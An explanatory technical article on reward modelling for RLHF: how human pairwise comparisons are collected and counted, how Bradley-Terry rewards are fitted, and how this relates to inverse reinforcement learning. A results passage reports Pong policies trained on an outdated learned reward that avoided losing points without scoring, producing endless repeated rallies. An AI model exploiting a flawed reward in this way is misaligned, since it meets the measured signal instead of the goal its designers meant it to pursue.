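# Learning reward functions from counted human preferences, and the link to inverse reinforcement learning

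## How human comparisons are collected and counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a formula, called a reward function, which gives each output or behaviour a number that training then tries to raise. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. There is no such score for summarising a post, but most people can say which of two summaries is better. RLHF collects such judgments and fits a reward function to them.

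The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that gives the probability of each action or output. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model. The reward model is a second neural network that acts as the reward function. It takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs one number.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI paid labellers to pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post, and collected 64,832 comparisons. They trained a reward model to predict those picks, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The cycle can repeat, with people comparing the new policy's summaries. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written reference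 summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate human summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to general instructions, with a team of 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT.

### Why people compare and do not score

People use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 out of 5 is another's 3. Comparisons avoid this problem because people only have to say which of two things they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point and adds that comparisons are often more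 reliable.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators at the data company Scale AI rate two responses separately from 1 to 5 and then compare them. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the rating scale was too coarse to register the difference in those pairs.

Ratings can still be good training data. The same group trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, the plain comparison model 91.5, and the best model, which used both, 94.1. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on how easy they are for people to answer than on proof that they produce a better reward.

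### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a cyclist rides to work every day by a route that takes five minutes longer than the shortest one and avoids a steep hill. An observer who assumes that she chooses sensibly can infer that she would rather ride five extra minutes than climb the hill, and could use that to plan a route for her in a city she has never visited. But she might instead take the longer route because she likes a bakery on it, and her rides would look the same. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list this ambiguity among the persistent difficulties of IRL, along with its need for good demonstrations.

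Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons to avoid the need for demonstrations. People cannot easily show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to do a backflip, but they can recognise one. Choosing between two clips is also behaviour, so an observer can try to infer a reward from it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, remark that the RLHF literature seldom mentions IRL even though the two problems are closely related.

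### Origins

Psychologists were turning comparisons into scales long before anyone trained neural networks on them. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, a way to place items such as weights or handwriting samples on a scale. People compare the items two at a time, and the proportion who judge one greater than another gives the distance between them. He soon applied the idea to attitudes and values, which have no physical measure. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described the paired-comparison model that most reward models still use, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) set out the corresponding rule for choices among more than two options.

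Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent 2011 papers, by Akrour and co-authors and by Cheng and co-authors. Some early systems handled only small problems and built rewards from hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up in 2017 with neural networks and short clips. Their contractors compared clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer, so between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the Atari and simulated-robot tasks. They called the method learning from preferences, and the name RLHF came later.

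### What people are asked to record

The simplest record of a human preference is one choice between two outputs. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), each data point is a prompt and a pair of responses. Meta collected over a million binary comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), and chose the binary form mainly because it allowed more varied prompts.

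Designers also have to decide whether to allow ties. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that two clips were equally good, or that they could not compare them. They stored each judgment as two numbers that add up to one: (1, 0) for the first clip, (0, 1) for the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. They left pairs that people could not compare out of the database. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by marking both responses as invalid.

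On many forms, annotators also rate how much better the preferred response is. HelpSteer2-Preference uses a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), where −1 and +1 mean slightly better and there is no zero. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. He notes that Anthropic's early work collected eight-point ratings but reduced them to a binary signal before training.

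Discarding the grades of preference strength probably wastes a little information. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the grades from HelpSteer2-Preference. Giving strongly graded pairs more weight raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, while requiring a larger reward gap for those pairs left it at 91.5. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used the "slight" and "clear" grades in another dataset, MultiPref, and found a statistically insignificant gain of 0.6 points on a newer version of the benchmark. Grades also seem to depend on who manages the annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, hired two vendors, and one vendor's grades clustered around "better" while the other's clustered around no difference. They suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators to express stronger preferences, though the second vendor's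 prompts may also have been easier.

In the last common form, labellers compare more than two outputs at once. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank several responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, but they are not six independent votes because they all come from one person. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four responses, which gives three pairwise comparisons but leaves the order of the other three responses unknown. Even the researchers on that project agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

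### How many people judge each pair

Researchers study vote counts using datasets with small panels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the panels of MultiPref and of HelpSteer2, the rating dataset on which HelpSteer2-Preference builds.

| Dataset | What each person records | People per pair | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Which response is better, and whether slightly or significantly; ties allowed | 4 | About 10,000 pairs |
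| HelpSteer2 | A separate 1–5 rating for each response | 3–5 | About 12,000 pairs before filtering |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | A grade from −3 to +3, no tie | 3–5 | 7,118 pairs after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | A grade from −3 to +3, no tie | 3–5 | 40,476 pairs |

MultiPref drew on 227 crowdworkers, and HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Large panels rarely judge the same pair, but *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reproduces a pair of summaries from the Stiennon data on which 22 votes split 11 to 11, next to another pair on which the vote was unanimous.

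A tally like 11 to 11 is a preference histogram, meaning the number of votes for each possible answer to one comparison. This descriptive phrase is not a standard term. Researchers usually write "vote counts", or "soft labels" when they turn the counts into fractions.

### From votes to training labels

Suppose ten people judge a pair of responses, A and B, and seven choose A. A researcher can keep all ten votes as separate training examples, use the vote share of 0.7 as the training target, or keep only the majority label, which records only that A won. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the vote share as the fraction of annotators who prefer a given response.

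| Votes for A and B | Each vote kept | Vote share for A | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 examples for A | 1.0 | A |
| 7 and 3 | 7 examples for A, 3 for B | 0.7 | A |
| 5 and 5 | 5 examples for each | 0.5 | None (a tie, or the pair is dropped) |

Training on each vote separately is nearly equivalent to training on the share of votes for A. If seven of ten voters prefer A and the reward model predicts that A wins with probability p, the ten separate votes add −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p) to the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes). The single soft label adds −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), a tenth as much. Both are smallest at p = 0.7. The only difference is that keeping each vote gives more weight to pairs with more voters.

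A majority label records only which option received more votes, so a 10–0 pair and a 7–3 pair look identical. Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both describe majority labeling as the standard practice.

Real pipelines are often more complicated than any of these. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three grades closest to one another and rounded to the nearest whole number. They discarded pairs whose three grades spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of tasks, and pairs whose rounded average was zero, which removed another 22%. If a pair's grades are −1, −1 and +1, two of the three people prefer the first response, so a majority vote would keep the pair and the vote share would be 0.67. But the average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, so this method discards the pair.

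This kind of cleaning raises measured agreement. The raw HelpSteer2-Preference grades scored 0.489 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the filtered grades scored 0.878. A reader who sees only the second score will think the annotators agreed far more than they did. Often, only the cleaned labels are public. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were first released in aggregated form, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual answers with the creators' support.

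### When a pair has only one vote

In large-scale RLHF, each comparison typically appears only once, according to Kaufmann and colleagues' work on ResponseRank. Every pair's tally is then 1 to 0, so there are no repeated judgments of the same pair to pool.

Even when each pair of answers gets only one vote, the reward model pools votes across similar pairs. Suppose a thousand different prompts each have a short answer and a long one that are otherwise equally good, and voters pick the long answer in 700 cases. The reward model has one set of weights for all thousand pairs, so if nothing else in the text distinguishes the 700 from the 300, its best prediction is about a 70% chance for the longer answer in every case. In effect, it has fitted a histogram over a group of similar pairs, and also over all the people who voted on them, since the model normally gets no information about who they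 were.

Which pairs count as similar depends on the features the network has learned. Researchers don't choose the groups and can't read off the tallies afterwards. The method also assumes that the network generalises rather than memorises, but a large enough network can memorise each isolated vote and treat it as certain. Overfitting may also occur when pairs have several votes. Kaufmann and colleagues trained an ordinary comparison model on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. The model's predictions on held-out pairs were worse after three passes through the training data than after two, and the researchers suspect that it had begun to overfit.

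### Where comparison-based rewards stand now

Human comparisons dominated the later training of language models in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, but they no longer do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, September 2026) treats preference training as one of three methods, between supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, so it needs no reward model of human preferences.

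Automatic checks have replaced human comparisons where an answer key exists, but they are not much help elsewhere. Wang and colleagues argue this in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, using the example of an engaging story, whose pace and creativity no program can verify. They note that the groups who introduced rule-based rewards also stress the need for human feedback in such domains. Lambert likewise sees preference training as suited to style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

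AI-written labels compete more directly with human ones, since an AI judge can fill in the same form as a human annotator. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 picked the better response only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench and tended to favour its own answers. That model is old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current judges. Their other evidence is perhaps stronger. In May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although they had the best AI judges available.

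Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many newer teams skip human annotation and rely on AI feedback or on reward models that others have trained.

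## How a reward function is fitted to the counts

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one number, its reward r, and turns the gap between two rewards into the chance that a person prefers A to B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that response A beats response B is the logistic function of the gap between their rewards, usually written σ(r_A − r_B). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable.

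An older notation uses positive strengths in place of rewards. If each response has strength π = exp(r), then A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B), so a response of strength 4 beats a response of strength 2 four times in six. The odds are the ratio of the strengths, here 2 to 1, and the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds. Ernst Zermelo worked out this model for chess players in 1928, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

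### From votes to a loss function

Suppose 30 people compare A with B and 20 of them choose A. If the model gives A a probability p of winning each vote, and the votes are independent, the probability of a 20–10 result is p²⁰(1 − p)¹⁰ times a constant. The constant is the number of orders in which the votes could have arrived, and it doesn't depend on the rewards. Every other pair contributes a factor of the same form, and the product of these factors is the likelihood of the whole table of votes.

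Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise. Write c_ij for the number of people who preferred response i to response j, and p_ij for the model's probability of that choice. Then

loss = −Σ (c_ij log p_ij + c_ji log p_ji), summed over all pairs.

This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for two-class classifiers. When a pair has only one vote, it becomes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the form in most papers on reward models. Some codebases use log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which Lambert shows is equivalent. The loss on one vote is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.007 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 5. When the chosen response's reward is much lower, the loss is roughly equal to the difference between the two rewards.

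Lambert also points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. For the 20–10 pair, maximising the average probability of the recorded votes means maximising 20p + 10(1 − p), which is largest when the model gives A a probability of p = 1, even though a third of the voters chose B. The log-likelihood, 20 log p + 10 log(1 − p), is largest at p = 2/3, A's actual share of the vote.

### Four assumptions

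The model first assumes that all voters share one reward function and that disagreement is random error around it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes annotators under this assumption as interchangeable sensors of one value system. If 30 people vote 20–10 for A, the model treats each of them as having had a two-thirds chance of choosing A. But the counts and the fitted rewards would be the same if 20 people would always choose A and 10 would always choose B.

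The votes must also be independent once the rewards are fixed. The six comparisons taken from one person's ranking of four responses are not independent, so treating them as separate evidence makes the fit look more certain than it should.

The assumption about noise, which goes back to Thurstone, is that a person perceives the quality of each response with some random error and picks whichever seems better. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if each error has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, because the difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution. Hamilton and colleagues describe Thompson and Singh's 1967 argument for this choice. If a person's impression of an item is the strongest of many small stimuli, its error typically has a Gumbel distribution, whereas if the impression is the average of those stimuli, the error is normal, which gives Thurstone's own model.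 *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reaches Bradley-Terry by a similar route, as a special case of a wider family of models in which the quality of a response is itself uncertain.

The exact shape of the noise rarely matters much. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will win 24 of 30 votes against C, and Thurstone's model predicts 24.2. The assumption that the noise is equally large in every comparison matters more. Suppose people can compare two jokes at a glance but struggle to compare two legal memos. If the noise in their judgments is twice as large for memos, the fitted gap between two memos will be half the gap between two jokes that differ equally in quality. A fitted reward gap is a difference in quality divided by the size of the noise, and the model cannot separate the two.

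Finally, options that people do not see must not affect how they choose between the options they do see. This requirement comes from Luce's Choice Axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is in the choice set (the options a person is assumed to have chosen from). Adding a terrible third response, for example, should not change these odds. The same axiom gives the Plackett-Luce model for rankings of more than two outputs.

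Together these assumptions imply that odds multiply, which anyone can check against a table of votes. If the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 2 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 4 to 1.

### A worked example

Thirty people vote on each pair of responses from a set of three, A, B and C. A beats B 20–10, B beats C 20–10, and A beats C 24–6. The rewards that fit these votes best are r_A = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, r_B = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and r_C = 0, which correspond to strengths of 4, 2 and 1.

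| Pair | Actual votes | Reward gap | Predicted chance for the first | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20–10 | ln 2 | 4/6 | 20–10 |
| B and C | 20–10 | ln 2 | 2/3 | 20–10 |
| A and C | 24–6 | ln 4 | 4/5 | 24–6 |

The fit is perfect because the odds in this table happen to multiply (2 × 2 = 4). The loss is still 53.2 over the 90 votes, or 0.59 per vote, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns 50% to every outcome. No choice of rewards can lower it, because the voters disagreed.

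A won 20 + 24 = 44 votes, B won 10 + 20 = 30, and C won 10 + 6 = 16. The predicted votes have the same totals. Every cell also matches here, but the totals would match even if the cells did not.

If A instead beats C by only 20–10, the odds of A over C no longer equal the product of the other two odds, and no set of rewards can reproduce all three results exactly. The best fit puts A's reward about 0.47 above B's, and B's about 0.47 above C's. It predicts 18.4 wins for A over B and 21.6 for A over C. The actual counts were 20 each, so both predictions are off, but their sum matches the 40 votes A won.

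### Why expected wins equal actual wins

The reason lies in the slope of the log-likelihood. Raise the reward of response i by a tiny amount. For each vote that i won against j, the log-probability of that vote rises at a rate of 1 − p_ij. For each vote that i lost to j, it falls at a rate of p_ij. Adding these up over all opponents gives

slope = Σ_j [c_ij (1 − p_ij) − c_ji p_ij] = Σ_j c_ij − Σ_j n_ij p_ij,

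where n_ij = c_ij + c_ji is the number of people who compared i with j. The first sum on the right is the number of votes i won. The second is the number the model expects it to win. At the best fit the slope is zero for every response, so the two are equal.

Zermelo rearranged the condition into a rule for computing the fit. The rule updates one strength at a time, setting it to the response's wins divided by the sum of n_ij / (π_i + π_j) over its opponents. The updates are repeated until the strengths converge.

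Hamilton and colleagues call the condition the retrodictive criterion, and report that the Bradley-Terry model can be derived starting from it. Many sets of win probabilities would match a given set of win totals. Bradley-Terry gives the set with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least information beyond those totals. So a person could reject the assumption that people noisily perceive a hidden quality and still use the model as the most cautious summary of how often each item won.

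The fitted rewards leave out much of the information in the votes. Once the number of votes on each pair is fixed, the win totals alone determine the rewards. Suppose that A beats B 30–0, B beats C 30–0, and C beats A 16–14. The majority preferences now form a cycle. But A still has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16, so the fitted rewards are again ln 4, ln 2 and 0. The model predicts that A will beat C 24–6, although most people preferred C. A researcher could not detect this error from the rewards alone. They would have to compare the predictions with the votes on each pair, which is impossible with one vote per pair.

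### Why majority labels make rewards grow without limit

If the votes in the original example are replaced with majority labels, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, with one label for each pair. A, B and C then have 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the best fit would have to give the same expected wins. No finite rewards can do this, because C's chance of winning would have to be zero and the logistic function never reaches zero. Once the rewards rank A above B and B above C, doubling them always lowers the loss. There is therefore no best fit, and an optimiser left running would keep pushing the rewards further apart.

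L. R. Ford stated the general condition in 1957. The fitted strengths are finite if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first at least once. The raw votes meet this condition, since even C won 6 votes against A, but the majority labels fail it because no item beats A.

In practice, something stops the rewards from growing and so determines how large they become. Often it is a penalty on large rewards. The table shows the fit to the three majority labels for three values of λ when the loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards.

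| Penalty λ | Gap between A and B | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| No penalty, original votes | 0.69 | 67% |

The order is A, B, C in every row, but the sizes of the gaps in the first three rows come from λ, a number the engineer picked.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same point about language models. A target probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, so training towards it makes overfitting more likely. A response that is only slightly better should have a target well below 1. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the drift towards certainty as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum.

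Vote shares fix the problem only for pairs on which people disagree. A unanimous pair has a share of 1.0, the same as its majority label, and unanimity is common with three or four voters per pair. Single votes have the same problem. In a typical language-model dataset, most responses appear in only one comparison, so each winner is undefeated and Ford's condition fails almost everywhere. If every response had its own free reward, the fit would diverge. Rewards stay finite because all the responses share one network and training stops early. Lambert reports that a single pass through the data is the most common practice.

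Lopsided pairs cause problems even when there are many votes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves a bound on the error in a fitted reward gap. The bound includes a division by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other, so it grows without limit as p nears 0 or 1. The paper therefore recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. However, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that labels on very similar pairs are noisy and expensive.

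### Single votes and vote shares

Training on all of a pair's votes is nearly equivalent to training on its vote share, and the same holds on average when the pair has only one vote. Suppose a fraction s of all possible voters would choose A, and the dataset contains the vote of one of them, picked at random. With probability s the loss is −log p, and with probability 1 − s it is −log(1 − p). The expected loss is

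−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p),

which is exactly the loss for training on the share s itself. The gradients agree as well. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is p − 1 after a vote for A and p after a vote for B, which averages to p − s. The only difference is scatter around that average, with a variance of s(1 − s). That is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and zero for a unanimous one.

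In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove the general version for any number of classes and test it on 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled. They trained one network on the full distribution of labels for each image and another on one label per image, redrawn from that distribution before each pass. The networks' average losses against the human distribution were 0.510 and 0.505, a difference that chance could easily explain. A network trained on majority labels did clearly worse, with a loss of 0.728.

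These image labels differ from preference data because the second network received a new draw on every pass. When the researchers kept each draw for 50 passes before replacing it, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A preference dataset with one vote per pair is an extreme case, because the draw never changes. The risk of memorising that draw is a good reason for the single pass that Lambert describes.

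### Only differences in reward are determined

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 100 + ln 4, 100 + ln 2 and 100 therefore fit the worked example as well as ln 4, ln 2 and 0 do. Setting C's reward to zero was a convention, and some researchers set the average reward to zero instead.

For language models, the reward function has a separate free constant for every prompt, because people almost always compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the general result that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. So if a reward model gives 3.1 to an answer about cooking and −0.4 to an answer about tax law, the votes provide no grounds for calling the first answer better. The difference may only reflect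 the constants the network happened to learn for the two prompts.

A bonus that depends only on the prompt mostly does not matter for policy training, because it is the same for every response the policy could write and so does not change which response is best. It does matter to anyone who compares raw scores across prompts, for example to discard training examples that score below a threshold.

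Under the model's assumptions, the votes determine the size of the gaps between rewards, since a gap of ln 2 always means odds of 2 to 1. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the fitted reward converges to the true one, up to an additive constant, with enough comparisons. But this theorem assumes that the model is correct, and its "true reward" is quality measured in units of the noise.

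### How ties enter

The standard model assigns no probability to ties, since its two probabilities add up to one. The simplest fix is to record a tie as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did. The loss on a tie is then −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½, so each tie moves the two rewards closer together.

When a tie counts as half a vote for each response, ten people who all find two responses equally good produce the same loss as ten people who split 5–5 with strong opinions on each side. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), both cited in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), extend the Bradley-Terry model to treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. This requires an extra parameter for how readily people declare ties.

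### From a table to a network

A table of strengths covers only the responses that people have judged. A policy in training constantly writes new responses, so the reward function must also score text that nobody has compared. Engineers therefore compute the reward from features of the text. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

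Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, write the reward function as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). Here x is the prompt, y is the response, φ is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent them (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and η is a list of weights, one for each number. The reward gap between two responses is then η · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]. If φ is held fixed, fitting this gap to votes is ordinary logistic regression on the differences in φ. In practice, training adjusts φ along with η.

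Expected and actual wins no longer match for each response, because responses do not have their own free rewards. The same calculation gives the weaker condition that, at the best fit without a penalty, each feature's total over the responses people chose equals the total the model expects. If word count were a feature, the fitted model would predict the right average length for chosen responses, even if it made mistakes on particular pairs.

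A vote raises the score of everything that distinguishes the chosen response. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. That vote alone is equally good evidence for rewarding any of these qualities. Only other comparisons, involving answers that have some of these qualities but not others, can separate them. If the data contain none, the reward for new text depends on how the network happens to generalise.

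### The experiments of Christiano and colleagues (2017)

In a 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues combined these steps for robots and video games, running three processes at the same time. In the first, a policy acted in the simulated world and learned from the current reward estimate. The second picked pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person. The third refitted the reward model to all the answers so far, or to the latest 3,000 in the Atari games.

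The clips were 1.5 seconds long in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in Atari. The reward model gave a reward to each time step, and the total over a clip replaced r in the Bradley-Terry formula. An Atari clip had 25 steps, so a clip that was better by 0.04 at every step had a total 1 higher and a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. Adding the rewards without weighting them assumes that people do not care when in the clip something good happens. The loss was the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the recorded answers.

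They changed the basic recipe in several ways:

- **Random answers.** They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people slip even when one clip is obviously better. The predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(gap), which stays between 5% and 95%. A single mistaken vote can then add at most about 3.0 to the loss. In the plain model its cost grows with the gap and has no ceiling.
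- **An ensemble.** They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, rescaled each one separately, and averaged them.
- **Regularisation.** Each model held back about 37% of the data as a check. A penalty on large weights rose or fell to keep the loss on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.
- **Normalisation.** They shifted the rewards to an average of zero, since the comparisons leave the constant open, and rescaled them to a fixed spread (a standard deviation of 1 for robots and 0.05 for Atari).

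The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and selected those on which the three models' predictions differed most. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

They also made every episode the same length, because an episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. Fixed lengths also prevent a problem with the learned reward. The comparisons do not determine whether a constant is added to the reward at every step, and if a policy can prolong an episode, a positive constant favors longer episodes. When all episodes have the same length, the constant does not affect which policy is best.

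#### Results

All the main tasks had a true reward that the policy never saw, so the researchers could measure how well it did. For comparison, they trained other policies, some on the true reward and others on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which guided the policy earlier. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. There they were clearly better, apparently because the contractors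 were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the program were enough to match or come close to training on the true score. On Breakout and SpaceInvaders, policies trained on the program's answers improved a good deal but never matched those trained on the true score. Human answers worked about as well as the same number of answers from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer. On Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human answers beat one trained on the true score. Random exploration seldom overtakes another car, so the true score gave little to learn from at first, but people rewarded any progress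 towards overtaking.

The evidence is weaker than the number of tasks suggests. Each human result comes from one run, while the other results average three or five, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks. The contractors also worked from detailed instructions. For a hopping robot, they were told to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break near-ties. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The assumption of a single common utility was therefore close to true by design, because the researchers had written that utility into the instructions. The experiments show that the fitting method can recover a goal that people share, but they are weak evidence about what happens when people want different things.

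The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function, and they answered the comparisons themselves. The hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

#### What mattered in the method

They then removed parts of the method one at a time. Comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results in the robot tasks for the same number of comparisons. Fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons also gave much worse results in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where they had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither comparisons nor true total rewards gave consistently better results.

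The most striking failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start. The reward model was then trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy, so its scores became unreliable as the policy improved and reached situations that nobody had judged. In Pong, some policies trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

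## The view that the fitted reward is a hidden utility recovered by inverse reinforcement learning

According to the hidden-utility view, each person has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much that person wants it. People usually pick the option with the higher utility, so their choices are noisy evidence of a goal. This holds even without a written goal like the one Christiano and colleagues put in their contractors' instructions. Fitting a reward to the choices recovers the utility, apart from constants that comparisons can't determine. IRL makes the same inference from demonstrations, so on this view RLHF is a kind of IRL.

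### What inconsistent choices reveal

An observer learns little from someone who always picks the best option. The cyclist in the earlier example rides five minutes longer to avoid a steep hill. If she takes the flat route every day, she prefers it, but the observer cannot tell by how much. A reward of zero for every route also fits her behaviour, because every route is then optimal.

We can learn more from inconsistent choices, provided the inconsistency follows a known rule. Suppose she takes the flat route on 80 mornings out of 100 and the hill on the rest. If she chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, odds of 4 to 1 mean that the flat route's reward is higher by ln 4. On another trip, both routes are flat but one is five minutes longer, and she takes the shorter one two-thirds of the time. Five extra minutes therefore lower the reward by ln 2. Since the flat route in the first choice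 is five minutes longer than the hill, the hill must lower the reward by ln 4 + ln 2 = ln 8. That is three times as much as five extra minutes, so avoiding the hill is worth 15 minutes to her.

These numbers predict that she would take the only flat route about half the time if it took 15 minutes longer than the hill, a choice nobody has observed. The best argument for a hidden utility is that one small set of numbers accounts for choices in several settings and makes predictions about new ones that could turn out wrong. If the predictions keep succeeding, the numbers probably describe something stable about the person.

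### How maximum-entropy IRL works

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) turned this kind of reasoning into a general method and applied it to taxi drivers. It describes each trajectory τ, here a route, by feature counts f(τ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its counts, r(τ) = θ · f(τ), and the task is to find the weights θ.

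The method takes the average feature counts over all the demonstrated routes, f̃, and looks for a probability distribution over routes with the same expected counts. Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that if the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a policy with matching counts earns as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are.

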